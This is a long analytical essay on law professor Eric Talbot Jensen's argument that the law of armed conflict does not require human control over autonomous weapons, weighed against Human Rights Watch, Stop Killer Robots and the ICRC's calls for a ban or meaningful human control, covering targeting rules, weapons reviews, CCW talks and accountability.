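# Eric Talbot Jensen and the campaign to ban autonomous weapons or require meaningful human control

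## Jensen, his opponents and the law they disagree about

Eric Talbot Jensen is an American law professor and former Army lawyer. He argues that the law of armed conflict, the rules on how armies may fight, does not require a human to choose or approve each target. His argument concerns autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. By contrast, Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots have called for a preemptive ban on such weapons and for a legal duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

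Both sides accept that the existing law binds anyone who uses an autonomous weapon, but they disagree about whether complying with it is enough. Jensen judges an attack by whether it complies with the law, and thinks regulators should not care about "who or what is bringing about that compliance". His opponents do care, and many of them think a strike that breaks no rule of targeting is still wrong if a machine picked the victim. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based guardian of the law of armed conflict, stated this view in the title of a December 2026 post on its law blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*.

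### Jensen's career and writings

According to his faculty profile at Brigham Young University's law school, Jensen spent twenty years in the United States Army as a cavalry officer and as a judge advocate, or uniformed lawyer. He was chief of the Army's International Law Branch and deputy legal adviser to Task Force Baghdad, and he advised American forces in Bosnia and Macedonia. He joined the university in 2011 and took a year away in 2016–2017 to serve as special counsel to the general counsel of the Department of Defense. He also belonged to the expert groups behind both Tallinn Manuals (2013 and 2017), which set out how international law applies to cyber operations.

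Jensen makes most of his argument about autonomous weapons in two 2020 articles in *International Law Studies*, a journal of the US Naval War College. In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, he surveys what scholars, campaigners and especially states have said about human decisions in targeting. He finds no consensus among states and concludes that the law does not currently require a human decision. He accepts that states may still agree on such a rule, but wants them to keep developing these weapons in the meantime because he expects better compliance with the law and new ways of protecting people.

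The other article, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), is narrower. Jensen goes through the treaty rules on precautions clause by clause and finds no requirement that only a human could satisfy. The article began as a paper for a NATO centre's project on autonomous cyber capabilities, which explains why many of its examples concern malware and computer networks rather than drones.

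Jensen has continued to work on the subject. His list of publications includes a 2024 article with Makayla Beitler on battlefield artificial intelligence and war crimes prosecutions, and one with Megan Hofstetter on emerging technologies and targeting, forthcoming in 2026. In September 2025 he gave a talk on artificial intelligence and the recognition of surrender. Surrender is a hard case for his side because it immediately becomes unlawful to attack a soldier who surrenders, and the only signal may be a pair of raised hands.

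### The organisations on the other side

Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation based in New York, investigates abuses by governments and armed groups. It helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that started work in 2013 and now calls itself Stop Killer Robots. On its website, the coalition asks visitors to sign a call for a treaty banning killer robots, and says it wants new international law to ensure human control over force. The two aims have coexisted for years. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to start negotiating a legally binding instrument to govern the use of autonomous weapons.

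The ICRC's position is close to the campaigners', but it asks for less than a complete ban. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. The proposal could allow an autonomous weapon that attacks only warships.

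The critics also differ in what would change their minds. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds that nearly every critique rests on the idea that these weapons are unacceptable because they are not human. Some critics mean that machines will never be able to follow the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. Jensen can answer them on his own terms, because that is a prediction about performance that tests could confirm or refute. Others hold that a decision to kill requires a combatant who suffers psychologically and risks sacrifice, and test results have no bearing on that claim. Heller rejects both kinds of argument.

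### The rules of targeting

Most of the legal dispute turns on a few rules in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

*Distinction* is the rule that soldiers may aim attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A gunner may fire on a tank but not on the tractor in the next field. An object's status can change, sometimes within hours. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon that strikes the bus after the troops have gone has hit a civilian object.

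*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. For example, a commander may not blow up a single supply truck beside a crowded hospital if losing the truck would barely affect the enemy. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the law judges the decision by what the attacker could expect beforehand. There is also no common unit for weighing lives against military advantage. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on why this is difficult for software. Vague terms let commanders use their judgement and defend it later, but a system that learns from labelled examples needs precise labels, which hardly exist here.

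*Precautions in attack* are the practical duties that make the other two rules work. Article 57 of the Protocol contains them:

- Armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including those in which nobody fires. Jensen applies this even to self-driving supply vehicles.
- Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
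- They must choose weapons and tactics with a view to avoiding or minimising incidental civilian harm.
- They must refrain from an attack that would be disproportionate, and cancel or suspend one that turns out to be unlawful.
- Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

"Feasible" here means practicable in the circumstances, so the law does not demand certainty. But the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives is not enough for a soldier whose sensor has found a vehicle that could be either a launcher or an ice-cream van. The dispute over Article 57 is mainly about whether a human has to do the checking.

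The United States, whose military is the most important in this debate, signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind it. Customary law still does, because it binds states through practices they generally follow and regard as legally required. Jensen treats the precautions in Article 57(2) as customary, and therefore as binding on every state that wants to field an autonomous weapon. American officials use similar language. In a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes, Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, referred to "the obligation to take feasible precautions". But states outside the Protocol are careful about what they accept as customary law. Turkey, which is also not a party, joined a common text on autonomous weapons at the Geneva talks in September 2026, but its delegate denied that this amounted to recognising the text's wording as settled customary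 law, according to a United Nations transcript.

### Weapons reviews

The rules above govern attacks. Article 36 of the Protocol applies earlier, while a state is still developing or buying a weapon. The state must determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Before an army receives a munition that hunts air-defence radars, for example, reviewers would want to know whether its sensors can tell such a radar from the one at a civilian airport. The state carries out the review itself and need not publish the result, and no international body checks it. The United States, which Article 36 does not bind, reviews new weapons under Defense Department directives, one of which deals specifically with autonomy.

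Unlike an artillery shell, software that keeps learning may stop behaving as it did in testing. Jensen therefore calls for an initial review and for further ones whenever a weapon might "change, adapt, or 'learn' on the battlefield". He also says reviewers should establish that the weapon can apply distinction and proportionality, call off an attack when new evidence comes in, and choose correctly among several targets.

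Much of Jensen's case rests on weapons reviews. He finds no legal obstacle to autonomous weapons if they undergo "a rigorous weapons review", but concedes in the same article that states do not always strictly observe the duty to conduct one. His opponents do not dispute this duty; Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded delegates in March that Article 36 makes reviews a legal obligation. The doubt is whether a check that each state runs privately on its own weapons is enough to support his case.

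### The Geneva forum and its consensus rule

States have argued over autonomous weapons mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is a framework whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Campaigners have hoped for a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

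The parties took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group is open to all parties, other states, and international and non-governmental organisations. Campaigners and the ICRC can therefore speak and submit papers, but only the parties make decisions. The group's mandate from 2023 was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether that instrument would be binding. Its draft became known as the rolling text. The group can only make recommendations. The parties decide whether to open treaty negotiations, either at their annual meetings or at the review conferences they hold about every five years.

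Under the consensus rule, a proposal passes without a vote if no party formally objects, so a single government can block it. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, slightly more than half of the membership. That would have been enough under majority voting, but not under consensus. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the review conference in November ended without a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. In *Lowest Common Denominator*, Geith (2026) traces the long deadlock partly to several great powers that consistently oppose new rules, and partly to the coalitions that weaker states form in response. He finds that together these hinder the mutual concessions that a consensus rule normally encourages.

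Jensen's use of the word "consensus" needs careful reading. The CCW makes decisions by consensus, but customary law grows out of general practice, which need not be unanimous, so a blocked treaty does not by itself settle what the law already requires. Still, open disagreement among so many governments makes it hard to show that states generally regard human approval of each target as compulsory.

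### What counts as autonomous

Jensen quotes his fellow scholar Chris Jenks, who complained in 2016 that the international community "cannot even agree about what they disagree about", and the proposed definitions do conflict.

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, however much people do before or after. This definition focuses on the moment of choosing the target, which is when the ICRC fears a loss of human control.

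In a 2019 statement to the Geneva group, the United Kingdom said it was unhelpful to regulate by function. It argued that human control comes from the cumulative effect of many safeguards, from a weapon's development through to its operation, and that the right mix depends on where and how forces use the weapon. On this view, a weapon could pick its own targets and remain under human control if people had tested it well and set tight enough limits.

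Jensen borrows a third definition from the legal scholar Tim McFarland, under which a system is autonomous when it has an encoded goal and can act within its environment to pursue that goal. The definition includes nothing about targets or people, so an unarmed helicopter that flies itself to a supply depot would satisfy it. Jensen narrows it by adding that, for his purposes, the key feature is the ability to select and attack targets without human intervention. With that addition, he and the ICRC are talking about much the same machines. His example is the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours over an area that a person has designated and, without anyone approving each target, strike enemy radars that match its parameters.

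The Geneva group settled on something close to the ICRC's approach. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, and added that a system can still meet the definition if a human sets the target parameters. In September 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that delegates should read the final wording as depending on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He said the definition still covers a weapon that chooses targets within a class. He distinguished this from an attack on a specific group, such as a formation that the attacking personnel have identified themselves. He called the definition a "working characterization". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!,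 asked in its subtitle whether the group had reached consensus without agreement.

Jensen's article on precautions covers weapons that use artificial intelligence or machine learning to adjust how they make decisions, but excludes weapons "that are cognitive". He offers no test for telling the two apart. This mattered little in 2020, when the excluded weapons were hypothetical. A weapon that ran on one of the general-purpose models of 2026 would be harder to classify.

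## The call for a preemptive ban

Human Rights Watch first called for a ban in November 2012. In *Losing Humanity*, a report it wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, it urged states to prohibit by treaty the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that could choose and attack targets without effective human supervision. The ban would be preemptive because, in the organisation's view, armies did not yet have such weapons. Three later reports extended the case: *Mind the Gap* (2015) on accountability, *Heed the Call* (2018) on the Martens Clause, and *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) on human rights law, which also governs policing in peacetime.

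### The case for a ban

The oldest argument for a ban is that machines cannot apply the law. *Losing Humanity* describes a frightened mother who runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably recognise her fear and the children's game, while a machine might register one person running and two people armed. When fighters wear no uniform, telling them from civilians often depends on reading intentions in this way. Human Rights Watch also worried that machines would lack mercy. Soldiers sometimes hold their fire out of pity or refuse to shoot their own countrymen, and a dictator with robots would face neither restraint.

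In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch described an accountability gap, in which the family of a civilian killed by an autonomous weapon might find no one who could be punished or successfully sued. A court cannot punish the machine. It could convict a commander who sent the weapon out to kill civilians, but if civilians die through an error that nobody foresaw, the commander lacks the guilty mind that war crimes require. Superiors can also answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known and did nothing, but a machine cannot commit a crime. Immunity can block civil suits against governments and, in the United States, against military contractors.

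The dignity argument applies even when the weapon makes no errors. It holds that a machine cannot understand what a life is worth, so when it selects someone to kill, it treats that person as data that match a profile. Human Rights Watch considers this an affront to dignity even if the victim is an enemy soldier and the attack is otherwise lawful.

*Heed the Call* gives this objection a legal basis in the Martens Clause, named after the Russian delegate who introduced it at the 1899 Hague peace conference. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people whom no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons conflict with the principles of humanity because they lack compassion, and with the dictates of public conscience because the public opposes them. Its evidence of public opposition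 included opinion polls, open letters from scientists and statements by governments.

### What the two organisations now want

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots no longer ask for a ban on every autonomous weapon, though the slogan is still in use. In *A Hazard to Human Rights*, Human Rights Watch recommended a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be legal, subject to rules that keep them under human control. Stop Killer Robots wants the same. A ship's defence against incoming missiles could stay in service under such a treaty if the crew kept enough control over it.

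Human Rights Watch has also widened its focus beyond autonomous weapons. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, concerns the use of AI to decide whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh expected civilian harm. Much of that software only advises people, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

### "Already unlawful"

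To the claim that machines cannot apply the law, Jensen replies that existing law already forbids states to field a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and that such a weapon should fail its weapons review. He quotes a 2019 British statement that nobody had produced clear evidence that existing regulation was inadequate, and that weapons that fell short of it would remain unlawful to use. On this view, a ban is redundant if machines never become able to comply with the law, and harmful if they do, because it would outlaw weapons that follow the rules.

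Jensen's approach assumes that existing law works as well as a ban would, even though each state reviews its own weapons in private. If a treaty bans a whole class of weapon, finding one in a state's arsenal is enough to prove a violation. Under Jensen's approach, somebody must show that the particular model cannot distinguish combatants from civilians, and the evidence is probably in the owner's classified test data. States have preferred the simpler rule before. Armies could lawfully lay anti-personnel mines in fenced and marked fields, but most states have banned them.

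Still, Jensen is right that a prediction about machines is not a legal rule, and this prediction is less convincing than it once was. General-purpose AI models can now often describe a scene like the one with the toy guns when given a photograph of it. It is less clear whether a weapon could do so through smoke, on a small onboard computer, while an enemy tries to fool it.

### Whether machines would protect civilians better

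Jensen also thinks the law gives armies a reason to want these weapons. Article 57 requires attackers to choose, among targets of similar value, the one that endangers civilians least, and a machine that can circle for hours gathering data may choose better. He quotes Charles Trumbull, another lawyer, who points out that machines do not get tired or frightened and do not seek revenge for dead comrades. Perhaps the best argument, from the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, appears in a footnote. The law cannot require soldiers to sacrifice their lives to protect civilians, but an army can risk losing a machine. A soldier who sees someone raise an object to his shoulder may feel he has to shoot, whereas a machine could wait until it is clear whether the object is a rocket launcher or a video camera.

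Jensen hedges this claim, writing that autonomous weapons may be a significant aid "to the extent" that they live up to expectations. He is less careful when he writes that their ability to assess battlefield data "will continually increase" because they keep learning. But Wells (2025) notes in *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* that representative training data are hard to compile for a battlefield, that there are few chances to validate a model in real combat, and that an enemy can corrupt the training data or feed the system fake signals. Wells is writing about software that sifts military data for evidence of crimes, but a weapon would have the same problems. Jensen also lists human failings that a machine would lack, such as fear and anger, but the list leaves out mercy, which a machine would lack too.

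Heller favours the use of autonomous weapons, partly because he expects them to be more accurate than people. Those who make this comparison often cite Afghanistan, where they attribute nearly half of all civilian casualties to human misidentification. Bo (2025), in a reply to Heller in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, rejects the comparison between humans and machines as a flawed framing.

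There are good reasons to agree with her. The Afghan figure shows that people make many mistakes, but not how many a machine would have made in their place. People also decide where to send an autonomous weapon, what it should look for and how long it may search, so some apparent machine errors result from human decisions. A system may be better than a human gunner at finding tanks in a desert but do much worse in a town. And a fault in a classifier is present in every copy of the weapon, unlike one gunner's bad judgement.

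None of this shows that machines will do worse. But Jensen's claim needs figures comparing a particular weapon, in a particular setting, with the people who would otherwise do the job, and he gives none.

### Who answers for a mistake

Jensen denies that there is an accountability gap. Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and he reads this as covering commanders at every level who send an autonomous weapon into battle, as well as people in research, production, review and approval. The drafting history supports the part of his reading that concerns commanders. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and several other delegations complained that the phrase was loose enough to burden junior officers with their superiors' responsibilities, but a large majority wanted a single provision for all situations, including close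 combat. Responsibility is also already spread along the chain of command for other weapons, since artillery crews routinely fire at targets they have never seen.

The history gives less support to Jensen's argument about engineers. Someone who trained a classifier three years before the war has not planned or decided upon an attack in any ordinary sense. Switzerland even announced that it would interpret the duty as applying only to high commands.

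A bigger problem is that neglecting a duty is not necessarily a crime. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that finds and attacks air-defence radars. It has passed its review, he has checked the area for civilian radars, and he has set sensible limits on where it may go. It misidentifies a signal and destroys a weather station, killing the staff. He took every feasible precaution, so he has probably not even breached Article 57. If he had been careless, he would have breached it, but war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness. A prosecutor would have a real case only if, say, the commander knew that the weapon had confused civilian and air-defence radars before and launched it anyway.

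So a commander's duty to plan carefully does not ensure that anyone is criminally liable for an unforeseen machine error. Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, expects autonomous weapons to cause serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and concludes that nobody can or should be held criminally liable in such cases. She proposes making states pay for the harm instead.

Jensen comes close to conceding the point. He cites Laura Dickinson, a law professor who recommends administrative accountability, meaning inquiries, sanctions and reforms within the military or the wider government. She thinks it would be particularly useful for autonomous weapons because criminal law's intent requirement may often stand in the way. Her proposal supports Jensen's broad view of accountability, but it also implies that criminal law will often fail. His denial of a gap holds if accountability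 means that somebody had a legal duty and the military can discipline them for neglecting it, but not if it means that somebody will stand trial. States must still answer for their forces' violations, whatever anyone intended.

Human error also leaves gaps in accountability. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly ask why machines should meet a standard that soldiers do not. Bo answers that gaps in accountability for mistakes in war are not inevitable, whether or not AI caused the mistake. That seems the better reply for campaigners, but it supports stricter law for everyone, which a ban on one kind of weapon would not provide.

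In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) find an accountability "chasm" even where people make the final decision. Their case study is Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel, two systems that recommend targets, in Gaza. They want courts to treat such systems as "digital subordinates", so that commanders, and even developers and procurement officers, could be criminally liable for the results. People who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely would be liable as accessories. Scharf and Bazzy think judges could do this without entirely new rules, which fits Jensen's position, but their proposal assumes that Article 57 has not already closed the accountability gap.

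According to Wells, Jensen's 2024 article with Makayla Beitler is about how to prove war crimes with evidence that AI has gathered, and does not address the call for a ban. Jensen and Chris Jenks had outlined the problem in *Year Ahead*, a 2023 post on the blog Articles of War. If an AI system steers an unmonitored drone, sharpens its images and adds facial recognition, a prosecutor who wants to show the result in court has no single witness who can vouch for all of it. Beitler and Jensen propose calling several experts, one for each part of the process. Wells finds this persuasive but notes that it still needs testing in practice.

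Such evidence can help convict people. Wells describes a Ukrainian case in which a reconnaissance drone filmed an attack on a civilian couple's car and soldiers throwing the wounded husband into a ditch. Investigators identified a Russian company commander with the help of intercepted phone calls, and a court sentenced him in absentia to fifteen years. An autonomous weapon's logs might similarly show what its commander knew, if his government released them. They would not help convict a commander who had no idea that anything would go wrong.

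### Dignity and the Martens Clause

Jensen leaves the dignity argument largely unanswered. In his article on precautions, he quotes the ICRC's view that ethics demands "human agency and intention" in decisions to use force, then turns to accountability and never returns to it. His closest reply is a remark by Paul Ney, which he quotes twice, that there is nothing intrinsically valuable about operating a weapon manually. Campaigners believe the opposite, and Ney's remark gives them no reason to change their minds. Jensen could say that he was writing about what the law requires now, but the campaigners want to change the law, and ethics matters in deciding whether to do so.

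Jensen could answer that a soldier killed by a shell fired at map coordinates from twenty kilometres away gets little recognition as a person either, and that the law permits such an attack. He could add that people living near a battlefield might well accept a machine's decision if it made them less likely to die. The campaigners can reply that somebody still chose to fire the shell, and that they do not want to hand that choice to a machine.

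Jensen reports Kurosaki's argument that the Martens Clause would count in favour of autonomous weapons if they spared more civilians. Kurosaki holds that the humanitarian purpose of the law is to protect "the inhabitants and belligerents", and "no more and no less". This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that humanity requires a human at the controls, but it depends on the same unproven forecast about performance. It also doesn't address public conscience, to which Human Rights Watch's polls are relevant.

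Human Rights Watch relies on the Martens Clause, which Articles of War's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* lists alongside distinction, proportionality and precaution as a principle that these weapons must satisfy. But lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself. It is worded for cases that treaties do not cover, and Jensen believes that the rules on targeting already cover autonomous weapons.

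His articles do not address the 2025 report's concern about policing. Police may generally use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, so a machine that complied perfectly with the law of armed conflict could still kill unlawfully if police used it.

### Weapons already in use

Jensen ends his article on precautions by predicting that bans are "unlikely to be successful", especially given the success of autonomous weapons already in use. So far he has been right, since states have not agreed on any treaty banning autonomous weapons.

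This is weaker as an argument against seeking a ban. Armies had used anti-personnel mines for decades before states agreed to ban them in 1997, after a campaign that Human Rights Watch helped to found. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. States can therefore ban an established weapon, but the ban is weakest among those that think they may need it, and many will probably think they may need autonomous weapons. However, Jensen's examples are mostly weapons that attack radars or incoming munitions. Their success is little evidence about weapons that target people, which campaigners most want to prohibit.

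### Ostriches and butterflies

Jensen was more impatient with existing law a few years earlier. In *The Future of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2014), he complained that the law always lags behind the way armies fight, and described two possible responses to new technology. One is to act like the mythical ostrich and insist that the current rules are sufficient and that every technology must fit them or stay unused. The other is to act like the *Heliconius* butterfly, which evolved alongside the passion vine and became able to absorb the vine's defensive toxins and use them against its own predators. He wanted lawyers to foresee where new weapons would strain the law and to adapt it before anyone used them "with devastating effect".

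Jensen's position in 2020 seems largely to disregard the case for new law. States may not use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the existing rules, and he sees no need for a new rule for those that can.

Jensen's 2014 article, in which he expected current law to be enough for most future conflicts, fits better with his latest one. In *Emerging Technologies and Targeting During Armed Conflict*, Hofstetter and Jensen (2026) consider the law's core principles robust but expect growing pressure on how armies apply them, including on what counts as an attack. They favour recalibrating existing norms over "wholesale legal reform". In a 2013 lecture, Jensen also wanted the law to evolve so that new technology would comply with its foundational principles.

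The 2020 articles can also be reconciled with the others, because a lawyer can deny that a rule exists today and still want the law to develop. But a rule on human control, adopted before these weapons spread, would be the kind of anticipation Jensen called for in 2014. To oppose it, he has to show that it would be a bad rule, for example because it would cause more civilian deaths than it prevented. He can support that claim only with his expectations about how well the machines will perform.

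## The demand for meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. The group began circulating papers on the idea in 2013. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, a serving US Army lawyer, traces the phrase's use in diplomacy to the group's briefing paper for the 2014 expert meeting in Geneva. In that briefing paper, the group argued that law and military practice already implied an expectation that people control "when, where and how weapons are used".

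In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes reduced the demand to two premises, which Jensen quotes. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. The second premise is the reason for the word "meaningful", and it rules out some arrangements in which a person formally approves every shot. American forces use a gun system called C-RAM to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A former operator, whom DiNapoli quotes, described his part as pressing a button to authorise the weapon, with close to the minimum time a human needs to react.

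Human Rights Watch raised the same worry in *Losing Humanity*, before the phrase "meaningful human control" was in use. *Losing Humanity* distinguished weapons with a human "in the loop", which fire only on a human command, from those with a human "on the loop", who can override the machine, and those with a human "out of the loop". It argued that a supervisor with too little real oversight is effectively out of the loop. Human Rights Watch now asks for a treaty against weapons that lack meaningful human control, so it presumably wants more than a nominal supervisor.

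The ICRC bases its position on the targeting rules. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it says these rules "require context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and that any AI system used in an attack, even one that only gives advice, must leave combatants able to make those judgements. Somebody has to judge the attack on a particular radar, at a particular place and approximate time, because a general judgement that radars of that type are military is not enough.

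DiNapoli compares four quite different attempted definitions from 2014 to 2017. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, wanted the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate and a quick way to abort. Taken literally, that would outlaw a lot of ordinary artillery fire. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked for informed and conscious decisions, a tested weapon and trained operators, but did not ask for the ability to intervene after launch. Article 36 and the ICRC both wanted some possibility of intervention, and the ICRC added limits on targets, area and duration.

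Rebecca Crootof also pointed out in 2016 that nobody had settled which level of command must have control. The commander who sets the rules of engagement has one kind of control, the commander who orders a particular attack has another, and the soldier who carries it out may have a third. With an autonomous weapon, both commanders may have done careful work while nobody fills the soldier's role. Whether the weapon is under human control then depends on which level counts.

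### Jensen's standard

Jensen thinks the search for meaningful human control is a distraction. In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, he argues that the legal standard for weapons using machine learning should be the "best application possible" rather than the "best application humanly possible". A machine that could pick out fighters in a crowd better than any soldier could then act without waiting for a soldier's decision and being bound by the soldier's mistakes, as the second standard would require. *The human nature of international humanitarian law* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog that does not represent the organisation's views, had already drawn the contrast in nearly the same words. It added that some people will argue that states have an obligation to develop such weapons if they would spare more civilians. *Machine Learning Weapons* (2020) goes further,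 suggesting that human control may become "unnecessary or even detrimental" to compliance.

Jensen says he is echoing a speech Paul Ney gave at an Israel Defense Forces conference in 2019. Ney said that existing treaties aim for distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, and "do not seek to enhance 'human control' as such". Human control can help achieve these aims, he said, but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". He also warned against new principles that would stigmatise technologies that could improve compliance.

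Ney is right that the treaties do not mention human control, but it is unclear what the omission implies. The diplomats who negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s may have assumed that people would choose the targets. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes on this point, calls the human-centred approach "merely a product of the history" of the law and wants to explore alternatives. A critic could accept his history and conclude that the rules already presuppose that a human chooses the targets.

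The lack of consensus among states also does not establish Jensen's conclusion that the law requires no human decision. Disagreement may well show that states have not created a new rule, but it cannot show what existing rules mean, which is what the ICRC's claim is about. Tim McFarland, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), is more careful. He sees no rule that would necessarily preclude "a degree of reliance on machines", and the ICRC could agree with that.

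### Article 57, clause by clause

Jensen's article on precautions partly fills this gap by addressing the text of Article 57. He reads the provision as prescribing "a particular analysis that must be completed", and sees nothing to stop a machine from completing that analysis.

Jensen starts with the duty of constant care, which he also applies to unarmed machines. For example, a drone that loses its radio link must not crash into a house. He treats this as a matter of design, so the people who build and use a system must ensure that it can exercise constant care. For cyber operations, he relies on the second Tallinn Manual, whose experts thought the duty required awareness of the situation throughout the operation, not only during preparation. But the passage he quotes forbids "individuals involved in the planning and execution process" to ignore the effects on civilians, so the experts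 seem to have assumed that individuals would be keeping watch.

Jensen notes a common belief that verifying a target under the principle of distinction requires human discretion. He replies that there is no legal basis for saying that a machine cannot comply, except the assertion that humans must be involved, which states have not accepted as binding. He assumes that the technology of 2020 could not exercise humanlike judgement, but thinks this does not settle the legal question. He concedes that a weapon that cannot apply distinction remains unlawful.

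Jensen has less difficulty with the duty to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm. He argues that most targeting rules apply regardless of technology, and quotes the legal scholar Marco Longobardo, who says that the rules protecting civilians are the same for swords, muskets, drones and robots. In Jensen's view, an autonomous weapon must also be capable of applying this rule, and "no additional legal requirement exists". The same rules do apply to the weapons on Longobardo's list, but swords and muskets do not choose their own targets, and a law that applies to any weapon can still rest on assumptions about who is using it.

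On proportionality, Jensen again follows Kurosaki. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable military commander would have decided, and Kurosaki argues that this standard is not intrinsically tied to human commanders and could adapt to machines. Jensen adds that in the debate over autonomous weapons, nobody disputes what the rule requires, only whether the weapons can apply it. He admits it is unclear what technology will allow, and says that a state must meet the requirement to field such a weapon.

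Jensen's most demanding condition concerns the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. He accepts that some attacks cannot be recalled once launched, and quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's observation that people have used weapons without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult. But the attacker must keep checking until launch, so every autonomous weapon must be able to call off an attack, whether the evidence comes from outside or from its own sensors. It is unclear how this applies to a munition that circles for hours. If the attack begins at take-off, the catapult comparison would excuse the attacker from much of this duty. If it begins when the munition dives, the duty continues throughout the search, and the munition needs either a radio link or sensors good enough to detect a change. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule much better.

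Jensen says that choosing the least dangerous of several similar targets "inherently requires judgment", and that an autonomous weapon would have to make that choice correctly. He evidently thinks the judgment need not be human, which his opponents dispute.

### The pilot who cannot see the target

Jensen's best evidence that human control was never as direct as campaigners imagine is an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot flies out to bomb an enemy position. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has reviewed the target, and the pilot has received a briefing and has the details loaded into the aircraft. Bad weather hides the target, and the pilot relies on superiors to have checked the target, on the on-board computer to suggest when to release the bomb, and on the guidance system to steer the bomb. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or does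 a legal analysis.

Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control may not be the best way to think about targeting, and that it would be better to recognise how military organisations distribute control among many people. Jensen uses the example to support his broad reading of "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

The pilot's case is a good answer to anyone who thinks the person at the trigger must always decide. But in Ekelhof's story, people chose and checked that particular position before the pilot took off. When a weapon finds its own target, nobody in the chain may have considered that target. The example supports sharing human control among the people in the chain better than it supports removing human control.

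### A radar beside a clinic

The weapons Jensen lists as already in use include C-RAM and Phalanx, which defend against incoming munitions, and the Harpy NG. The Harpy raises harder questions because it searches for targets on land. In a hypothetical example, a commander sends a similar munition to search a rural district for six hours for a type of radar that only the enemy's air defences use. Her staff have found no civilians near the places where they expect radars. Four hours later, a radar switches on in the car park of a village clinic.

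Suppose first that the munition can recognise only radar signals. It has found a military objective, but it cannot detect the clinic and so cannot call off the attack to spare it. Jensen's test and the ICRC's both count against the weapon. The commander could say that she weighed the risk at launch, when it looked small, but this would be more convincing if the flight had lasted only twenty minutes.

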